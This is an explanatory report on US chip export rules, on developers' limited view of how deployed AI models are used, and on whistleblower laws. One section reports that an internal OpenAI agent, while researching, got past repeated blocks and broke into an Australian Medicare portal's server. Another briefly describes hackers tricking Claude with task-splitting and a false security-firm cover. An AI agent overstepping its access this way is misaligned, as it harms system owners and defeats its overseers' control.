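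About a week after the rule came out, CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* carried a Financial Times report that Nvidia had responded by telling Dell, Supermicro and other partners not to ship servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The report cited three people with knowledge of the matter, who said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment. The report did not list Brazil, the fifth country covered by the rule.

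The uncertainty also affected companies that had not broken any rule. "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution," an executive at a cloud provider told the newspaper, adding that the 90 days were already running and nobody knew how to apply for the licence. Two of the newspaper's sources said some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance.

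Southeast Asian governments mostly chose to cooperate. They had much to lose. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that the region would have about 75 percent of China's overseas AI computing by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. Thailand promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips, and warned that new projects might not be able to finish construction without the chips. Singapore planned to negotiate trusted access for its companies.

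Malaysia told data centre operators that use advanced chips to follow the US rule. On 30 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, also asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer (KYC) records, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. The request shows that a US company and, on request, a US agency could know who was buying chips in Malaysia when the Malaysian government did not. Malaysia also had no specific law against re-exporting the chips. Earlier in November Johari had said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. With both figures, Malaysian officials could compare servers with electricity use, as critics wanted Nvidia to do in the Supermicro case.

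BIS wants other governments to do such work. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But stricter rental rules could also increase smuggling. Tang and Tran warned in February that Chinese companies might buy hardware, including on the grey market, if they could no longer rent it.

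### Was renting already illegal, and can BIS regulate it?

Lawyers have most strongly criticised BIS's account of what its earlier rule covered. In the preamble, BIS maintains that its 2023 control on exports "for an entity" had always covered a Chinese company that remotely used more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing power. It encourages companies that read the old rule more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about earlier projects "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing.

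BIS can point to the words "for an entity", which are broad enough to include a company that has somebody else buy and run chips on its behalf. But BIS also advised that computing services fell outside its rules, and for years it let a large rental business grow in public. The dispute affects how much BIS can learn about rentals, as well as whether providers are treated fairly. A provider that applies for a licence by February has to describe its existing rentals, and the description might be evidence of a past violation. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before making any voluntary disclosure. Some providers may prefer to end a rental quietly, and BIS would then never learn how large it was.

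It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate rentals. Its authority comes from a 2018 law on exports. The agency's safest argument is that the new rule still controls chips, because it attaches a condition to their export and later use, as other end-use controls do. But where BIS requires a licence for the service itself, WilmerHale says the agency appears to be expanding its authority. The firm notes that BIS had supported a bill to change the law, apparently because BIS thought it needed the change.

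That bill is the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and WilmerHale still called it "proposed" on 18 November. Unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The rule remains in force. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the same terms as the first summaries. BIS is taking comments until mid-January and could amend those terms afterwards.

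The Act would matter most for data centres inside the United States. A server that goes from an American factory to Virginia is never exported, so the November rule gives BIS little power over a Chinese company that rents it from abroad. Tang and Tran's working group thought conditions on overseas data centres were "quite doable", because BIS can attach them to the export of the chips, but found conditions on domestic data centres legally more complex. The Act could give BIS a clearer basis for requiring a licence when the chips are in the United States. Until Congress passes something like it, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s can trigger a US licence requirement more easily if the chips are in Johor than if they are in Virginia.

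## What developers and governments know about deployed systems

A cloud provider can know who rented its chips without knowing how people use the finished model. The model's developer may know more, because users' requests often pass through computers the developer runs, but this depends on where the model is hosted.

### Four ways to deploy a model

If an intelligence analyst uses a model to summarise a thousand phone call transcripts through the developer's own website or programming interface, the transcripts reach the developer's servers along with her account name, payment details and network address. The developer can store the requests and answers, and can run classifiers, small programs that flag suspicious text.

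Developers keep users' text for different lengths of time. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the company kept business customers' requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept consumers' chats for up to five years if the consumers allowed training on them, and kept flagged chats for up to two years. Courts can override such terms. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, an obligation that lasted until September.

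Even complete logs may not show what a user is doing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. The hackers split the attack into tasks that looked harmless and told the model that they worked for a security firm. Anthropic says it found the campaign by investigating patterns of activity, which it could do only because it had the records.

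The analyst can also reach the model through another company's cloud. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models, Amazon did not store requests by default or pass them to the models' developers. Microsoft could keep requests to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud for up to 30 days to check for abuse, unless it had approved a customer's application to opt out. Customers of either service could keep a full log themselves. The developer can tell roughly how much customers use the model from what it is paid, but it seldom learns what they use it for.

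Developers see even less when their models run on a government's classified network. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this for Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security agencies. Monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts, and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic's contract terms forbid the military to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic cannot enforce those terms technically. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company can influence the military's use of a model only before deployment. Much of this comes from Anthropic's staff, but the government did not dispute it in court.

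The developer may still hear about failures. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and helped to fix it. A customer whose forbidden use works well has no such reason to contact the developer.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose learned parameters are free to copy, can run it on their own machines without contacting the developer again. The hosting website counts downloads, but one download can supply a thousand users. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Reuters learned this from the researchers' published papers. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the copy off.

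| Where the model runs | Who holds the records of use | How long they usually last |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Up to 30 days for most business use, longer for saved or flagged chats |
| Another company's cloud | Cloud provider and customer | From no storage to 30 days, plus any log the customer keeps |
| Classified network | Government and its contractors | As long as they decide |
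| User's own machines, with open weights | User | As long as the user decides |

The periods in the first two rows come from the 2025 terms, which companies often revise.

### What Microsoft could learn from its business records

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Its sources were leaked Microsoft documents and people inside Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such use. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

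On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that, as a first result of its review, the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He didn't name the unit, but The National (2025) relayed The Guardian's report that it was Unit 8200, an elite military spy agency. Microsoft had examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened the customer's files.

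A storage bill can test part of the allegation. According to the Israeli business site CTech, the unit reportedly had an unofficial slogan, "a million calls an hour". Suppose that each call lasts three minutes and takes up 13,000 bits per second, a standard rate for compressed mobile phone speech:

1,000,000 calls × 180 seconds × 13,000 bits per second ÷ 8 ≈ 290 billion bytes an hour

This comes to about 7 terabytes a day, or 2,600 terabytes a year. If the unit's storage had grown by only a tenth of that, Microsoft could have ruled out a million calls an hour at this quality. But growth of 7 terabytes a day would not prove that the files were phone calls, because about 130 video cameras recording continuously at 5 million bits per second would fill the same space.

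Emails and internal documents can reveal more about what a system is for, because a customer that needs help building a large one has to describe it to the provider's engineers. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He did not say that Microsoft had confirmed what was in the files. Microsoft's records were unlikely to show how many people the unit had recorded or what it did with the recordings.

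Smith also acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. After an earlier review of a related question, Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Like Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed, Microsoft's review could show little about the places it had not covered.

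The provider could instead open the files when it receives a serious allegation. That might settle the matter, but hospitals and foreign ministries use the same cloud and would have to trust that a false allegation couldn't get their own files opened. Microsoft compromised by acting on strong indirect evidence, but it acted too late to keep the files in place. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article.

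### Anthropic's question to Palantir

Claude reached classified users through Amazon's top-secret cloud and through Palantir, an American company that supplies software to the military. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the US seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Soon afterwards, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive at a regular meeting. The executive concluded that Anthropic disapproved of it and told the Pentagon so.

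Fox News' *Maduro raid questions trigger Pentagon review of top AI firm* reports a similar account from US officials, who said Anthropic had asked whether the military used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the account of the meeting false. It said it had talked about such matters with partners only in "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

The court record supports part of the officials' version. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation during a conversation with a military software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California does not name the vendor or the operation, but the description fits Palantir and the Maduro raid. The court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's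 performance, the law or something else. Both sides agree that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

Some conversation therefore probably took place, but the evidence doesn't show that Palantir told Anthropic how the military had used Claude. If the officials are right, Anthropic had to ask because it could not see for itself. The clearest flow of information was from Palantir to the Pentagon.

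The Pentagon objected strongly. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop its two restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable security risk and wrote that the company had worsened its "hostile posture" by questioning a use during active military operations. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

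In August the California court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Its opinion, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, refers to "alarm by the DoW and the prime contractor" after the executive's question (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that by October Palantir's technology chief considered the replacement complete.

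The Pentagon has a reasonable case for secrecy. A supplier that learns of an operation could leak it, and commanders don't want to wonder in the middle of a raid whether a company will object. But a restriction on use has little force if the company can't ask afterwards whether the customer kept to it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, two of the three appeals judges also held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as "manipulating" it under the law. Training is the main way Anthropic can influence a model it won't have access to after delivery, so the ruling makes that influence a legal risk. Other suppliers will probably ask fewer questions. The contract could name a few people with security clearances to review past operations and report only whether the military had kept to the agreed limits.

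### Use inside the developer's own company

Outsiders see least when a developer uses a model internally. No customers are using it who might complain, and if the developer runs it on its own chips, no cloud company has billing records. The developer may use the model for months before releasing it, and developers usually publish safety test results only at release. Unless an employee speaks up or the developer lets in an auditor, the first outsider to notice a problem may be someone the model has harmed.

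Internal models can also have fewer safeguards. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was running without the usual safeguards while researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

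The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated data and no individual medical histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

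### Measuring the delay

| Event | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
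| The prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 92 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed what its own agent had done. OpenAI already had the records, but found the incident only when it went back through "billions" of training and evaluation runs. It may have known slightly before 12 August, because the documents show only that its security team had written up the incident by then. Automated checks that flag an agent's unusual network activity on the same day would reduce the delay in discovering such incidents more than faster notification would.

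OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The national cyber security office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email, so a phone call to that office would probably have reached senior officials sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and for its response.

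Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way around, and that investigators would examine why government systems had not detected the breach. Better government monitoring might have revealed an intruder in June, but it would not necessarily have shown that the intruder was an AI agent or who was running it.

### Duties to report incidents and internal use

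The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines that start when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
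| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Act largely exempts research and testing before a developer puts a model on the European market. It also exempts some purely internal uses afterwards, if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the code, signatories should manage risks during development too, but the Act doesn't give the AI Office a general register of the models that companies run internally.

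California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The summaries are confidential, and the office doesn't get a list of a company's internal models or what they do.

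From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened.

If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare break-in, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the European code's five-day limit, or 27 August under California's law. All three dates are at least two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the incident probably doesn't count under California's law, which covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It fits better under the European code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, though it is doubtful whether the code covers an internal model that broke into a server in Australia. Even if a duty to report applied, the developer would report to its regulator in Brussels or Sacramento,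 and none of these rules clearly requires it to tell the foreign agency whose server its agent had entered.

*Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Australian government will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the law would shorten delays like the 29 days OpenAI took to send its email, but not the 54 days before that. To shorten that earlier delay, the law would also have to require companies to check their agents' activity within a set time.

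## Employees and other insiders who report violations

An insider knows things about a company or project through their work that outsiders don't. Outsiders learn some facts about chips and models only if an insider tells them. For example, OpenAI knew of the Medicare break-in for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and probably only people who worked at OpenAI could have warned the Australian government.

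The most important thing an insider can reveal in a diversion case is intent. An invoice shows that a distributor bought 200 servers, but an employee who attended the sales meeting may know that the distributor always meant to send them to China. Intent also matters legally. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) explains that exporters face criminal penalties only if they break the rules wilfully, and that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence that the company knew.

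Insiders also see false paperwork being made. The clerk who typed an end-user statement may know that nobody asked the end user, and a warehouse worker may have seen someone peel off the labels. Drivers and electricians can point to sites missing from the list that inspectors use to sample machines. An engineer at an AI company knows whether its publicly described safety test took place before or after the release.

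Some insiders know a great deal. The Guardian's sources on Microsoft's Israeli military customer, for example, could describe files that Microsoft itself had not opened. But most insiders see only a small part of their company. They may repeat office gossip, mistake a lawful transfer for a crime, or want revenge on a manager. A report is most valuable when it leads investigators to evidence that doesn't depend on the insider's word.

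### How a report becomes a penalty

For example, a shipping clerk in Penang who works for the Malaysian branch of an American distributor might notice that 170 servers worth about $50 million are booked to ship to Hong Kong, although their declared destination is a data centre in Johor. She would have to decide whether to ask why. The reason may be innocent, such as a repair, but if it isn't, asking may warn the people responsible.

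She must then choose whom to tell. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the think tank where Grunewald works, notes that members of the Semiconductor Industry Association offer anonymous internal reporting, though the association has not named the companies that do. An honest company can stop the shipment the same day it receives an internal report. Internal reporting fails if the scheme's organisers run the department that receives the reports, and prosecutors allege that Supermicro's diversion involved a co-founder. She could also go to the Malaysian police, who are nearer than BIS, but Malaysia had no specific law against re-exporting the chips. A journalist can publish what an agency might ignore, but can offer her much less legal protection.

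If an employee writes to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an official has to decide whether the tip deserves an investigator's time. The official can send a booking number, a sailing date and ten serial numbers straight to the server maker and the freight company, but has nothing to follow up if the employee writes only "This company smuggles chips." Many tips presumably go no further, some because they are worthless and others because the witness didn't know which details would help.

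After an employee reports a violation, investigators have to confirm the report without exposing her. If only three people in the office could see the booking for a shipment, and investigators visit the next morning, the employer can probably work out who reported it. Investigators can hide the source by starting from customs data or by checking several companies at once, but this takes time, and the shipment may leave before they finish. They are also short of staff. When Grunewald wrote in June 2025, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

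Enforcement can stall even after a report is confirmed, as Megaspeed's late blacklisting suggests. A criminal case may require the clerk to testify, and any fine still has to be collected.

In early 2025, Singapore authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting $390 million worth of servers. IAPS attributes the case to an anonymous tip and takes it as a sign that insiders are willing to come forward, although an anonymous source is not necessarily an insider. The tip came when the United States had no reward programme for export violations, so it is weak evidence that witnesses need one.

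### What the Senate passed

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a whistleblower programme at BIS for all violations of US export control law, not only those involving chips. Under the US Senate's text, any individual, including a foreigner, can be a whistleblower, except federal employees doing their jobs and people whom the US government has personally blacklisted. An employee of Megaspeed could therefore qualify, even though the company is on the Entity List.

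The information has to be "original", meaning that it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis, BIS doesn't already have it from someone else, and it doesn't come solely from a news report or a hearing. The person must also offer it before any official asks for it. Because analysis counts, an engineer who took apart a Huawei chip and recognised TSMC's work could claim a reward without having worked for either company.

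BIS would have 120 days from enactment to open a secure reporting website. People could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, though the Commerce Secretary could require a name before paying them. Within 60 days of a report, BIS would have to decide whether it is credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would also have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) gives 30 days for these updates, but the bill's text gives 90. The bill sets no fixed deadline for the investigation and requires only that it be done in a "reasonable amount of time".

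Awards are 10 to 30 percent of the fine that BIS collects. The Secretary sets the share according to how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The Senate text sets no minimum fine for an award, whereas the US House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* as introduced requires a fine above $1 million. Under the House version, the Secretary must also pay a whistleblower who qualifies. Under the Senate text the Secretary "may" pay, so a whistleblower could meet every condition and receive nothing.

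Senior figures and staff at firms that handle a company's compliance or internal audits are normally ineligible, because Congress wants them to fix problems from within. They become eligible 120 days after reporting internally, or if the company is obstructing an investigation or reporting was necessary to prevent serious financial harm. The same exceptions cover information that someone obtained by committing a crime, which IAPS thinks may go too far. The text does not expressly bar rewards for people who took part in the diversion, which will offend some people, although participants often know the most about it.

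Suppose BIS fines the clerk's employer $100 million over $50 million of servers. That is the maximum, because civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction.

| Outcome | Collected | Possible award |
|---|---|---|
| The distributor pays in full | $100 million | $10–30 million |
| It pays in full, and the clerk reported jointly with a colleague | $100 million | $5–15 million each |
| It goes bankrupt after paying part | $40 million | $4–12 million |
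| BIS fines a local reseller instead, which has $2 million within reach | $2 million | $200,000–600,000 |
| The case ends in prison sentences and seized servers, with no fine | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row reflects a gap in the drafting. The programme's stated purpose includes tips that lead to the forfeiture of property, but the clause on awards covers only fines, so a whistleblower would apparently earn nothing from seizures like those in the Hao Global case.

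The money comes from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The US Senate's text puts fines into the fund from cases that began with or depend on a whistleblower's information. The fund pays awards first. It also supports training, the website and the review of reports, and once all outstanding awards are paid, BIS can spend the rest on enforcement. At the end of the year, any surplus goes to the Treasury, except the estimated amount needed for outstanding awards.

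IAPS and Grunewald both argue that the penalties BIS already collects would get the programme going within a year or two. But under the deposit clause, a fine goes into the fund only if a whistleblower helped bring it about. The Senate text deals with this by making BIS pay the first costs from its existing budget. IAPS also warns that an agency that can spend fines on its own enforcement has a reason to seek unjust ones, and recommends using the fund only for awards and running the programme. The Senate text doesn't include that limit, but its yearly transfer to the Treasury keeps BIS from building up a reserve.

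An employer may not dismiss, demote, threaten or harass a whistleblower for lawfully reporting. A whistleblower who wins in federal court gets the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. But the Senate text defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Commerce Secretary, so an employee who tells only a manager and is fired before contacting BIS may have no claim. The Supreme Court interpreted similar wording in securities law this way in 2018. The House version also protects people who have reported only to their employer.

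### Status in Congress

The Senate unanimously passed its version of the bill in May 2026. A House committee had approved a version 43 to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which lists no vote by the full House. In June the sponsor, Representative Kean, tried to add it to the annual defence bill through the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The attempt apparently failed. The House debated only amendments that its Rules Committee had selected, and the Kean amendment in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* is about counter-drone technology.

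The whistleblower bill could also have passed as part of the Senate's defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names three chip bills in the defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, but not the whistleblower bill. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that negotiators had cleared the same three for the final package. The whistleblower bill is therefore probably not in the package, though Congress had not yet released the text. If the House doesn't act on the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

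### The record it copies

The bill is modelled on the whistleblower programme that Congress created in 2010 at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. In one of the programme's largest cases, three insiders reported that the brokerage Merrill Lynch was using customers' money for its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million, and the SEC gave the three insiders $83 million, or 20 percent. By mid-2025 the programme had awarded more than $2.2 billion. Each award is 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in its case, so Grunewald calculates that the total corresponds to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties.

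The SEC's whistleblower programme has a strong record of collecting fines, but its effect on crime is less certain. Grunewald calls its effect on violations "understudied", though some researchers credit it with reducing accounting fraud and insider trading. The programme also creates a lot of work. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 whistleblowers.

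Much of this depends on conditions that chip smuggling cases often lack. A company that sells shares in the United States has assets there and usually wants to stay in the market, so the SEC can make it pay. Chip smugglers often use small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia. BIS may need a foreign government's help to collect penalties from these resellers, and they may not have the money. Since 2011, the median annual total of civil and criminal export penalties has been $29 million, according to IAPS. Even if all the penalties in a median year came from tips and counted towards awards, whistleblowers would share at most $8.7 million, whereas the SEC has paid whistleblowers about $150 million a year on average.

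The SEC programme has attracted reports from more than 130 countries, but people abroad are harder to protect from retaliation. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York held that the programme's ban on retaliation did not apply abroad, and ruled against a Taiwanese compliance officer who said that Siemens had dismissed him for reporting suspected bribes in China and North Korea. The Senate text lets foreigners claim awards but doesn't clearly extend its own ban overseas, so the clerk in Penang could win $10 million and still be unable to sue over her dismissal.

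Defenders of the programme reply that many important suspects do have something to lose in the United States. Server makers and distributors often have their headquarters there, and a foundry such as TSMC depends on American customers and tools. This argument is persuasive for the cases involving the most money. Some of the largest alleged schemes also passed through the sales offices of American companies, where witnesses would have known a good deal. The programme would be least effective against a six-month-old shell company. To address such companies, BIS would need to reward information that leads to seized servers as well as to fines.

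Some witnesses can already seek a reward from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, which pays for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations. BIS has encouraged people with evidence of illegal exports to use this programme. But a tip that leads only to a civil penalty from BIS doesn't qualify for an award, and the programme doesn't cover diversions with no clear link to money laundering or sanctions violations.

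Grunewald also discusses letting private people sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, as they can when someone defrauds the government. That would help when BIS fails to act on a good tip. In 2024, however, a federal judge in Florida held such suits unconstitutional, and the government supported an appeal.

### Protection for staff of AI developers

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous usually has no export violation to report, so what she can safely disclose depends on where she works and what her job is.

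California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The activities need not be illegal, which makes this law broader than most. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

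SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect contractors. A network engineer who discovers an unannounced cluster would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that break no law. The recipients SB 53 lists for protected reports also do not include foreign agencies, which would have been a difficulty for anyone at OpenAI who wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in in August.

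The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive offers no reward, but it protects employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff who learn of a breach through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but a person may go directly to the authorities. The authorities must give a substantive reply within three months, or six in justified cases. The directive protects people who go public mainly when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

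The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to cover violations of the Act. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting website where people can write anonymously in any EU language and receive follow-up questions. The Commission said then that the directive's protection would apply to AI Act reports from 2 August 2026, so people who reported in the first months had confidentiality but less certain protection from retaliation. National courts and employment law provide that protection, so it helps an engineer in Dublin more than one in San Francisco. Because the Act largely exempts research and some internal use, an employee worried about an unreleased model may have no breach to report.

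In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan cosponsors, and a companion bill followed in the House. The act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to the public. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill provides for reinstatement and double back pay but no rewards. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it, and it too will expire when this Congress ends.

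### Non-disclosure agreements, trade secrets and classified work

Almost everyone at a chip or AI company signs a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal confidential information. Companies need these agreements because a departing employee could otherwise sell a chip design to a competitor. The agreements become a problem when they also bar employees from disclosing misconduct, or make employees think they do.

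In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the promise. That July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. American courts rarely enforce contracts that forbid reporting a crime to the government, but employees who don't know this may still keep quiet.

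The SEC fines companies for contracts that impede people from reporting to it, even when nobody has tried to enforce those contracts. The House version of the chip bill contains a comparable ban on impeding contact with the Commerce Department, while the Senate version forbids only retaliation. Adding the House's ban to the Senate version would be a simple improvement, because the ban would apply to a contract before a witness has to risk breaching it.

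Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people are immune from trade-secret liability when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in sealed court filings. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees. If an employer doesn't, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees when it sues an employee who wasn't given that notice.

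So the clerk's colleague at the American head office could send BIS a confidential customer list. She could not rely on the immunity if she sent it to a newspaper or the Malaysian trade ministry, and probably not if she sent it to the EU's AI Office. The immunity also does not excuse breaking into a computer to get the list. A careful witness asks a lawyer first and copies only what shows the violation.

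None of these laws lets a person disclose classified information to an ordinary regulator or the press, and the EU directive expressly excludes such information. If an Anthropic engineer with a security clearance learned that the military was using Claude for something the contract forbids, the engineer would have to report it to someone authorized to receive it, such as an agency's inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. This can work, but the government controls the inspector general's access, and neither the inspector general nor the committee has to tell Anthropic or the public anything.

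### Paying, protecting and recruiting

Rewards can give insiders a reason to delay reporting. Suppose a clerk reports when her employer has diverted $20 million of servers. The largest possible fine is $40 million, and the largest award is $12 million. If she waits until the total is $100 million, the fine can reach $200 million, and even the smallest award on that fine is $20 million. The Secretary can reduce her share for lateness, but not by enough to cancel the gain from waiting. The rule on original information may still lead her to report sooner, since she gets nothing if a colleague reports the same facts first. A weaker objection is that a reward may attract someone who cares about the money and not about smuggling, and a defence lawyer will tell the jury so. But a witness's motive doesn't affect whether a bill of lading is genuine, and the reward partly compensates a witness who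 may lose a career.

Grunewald points out that conspirators who staged a violation to collect a reward would lose money, because they would pay a $10 million fine and receive at most $3 million back. An employee could profit only by leading the employer into a violation and letting it pay the fine. Grunewald knows of no such case in other successful programmes, which is somewhat reassuring, but an employee who had done this would be unlikely to reveal it.

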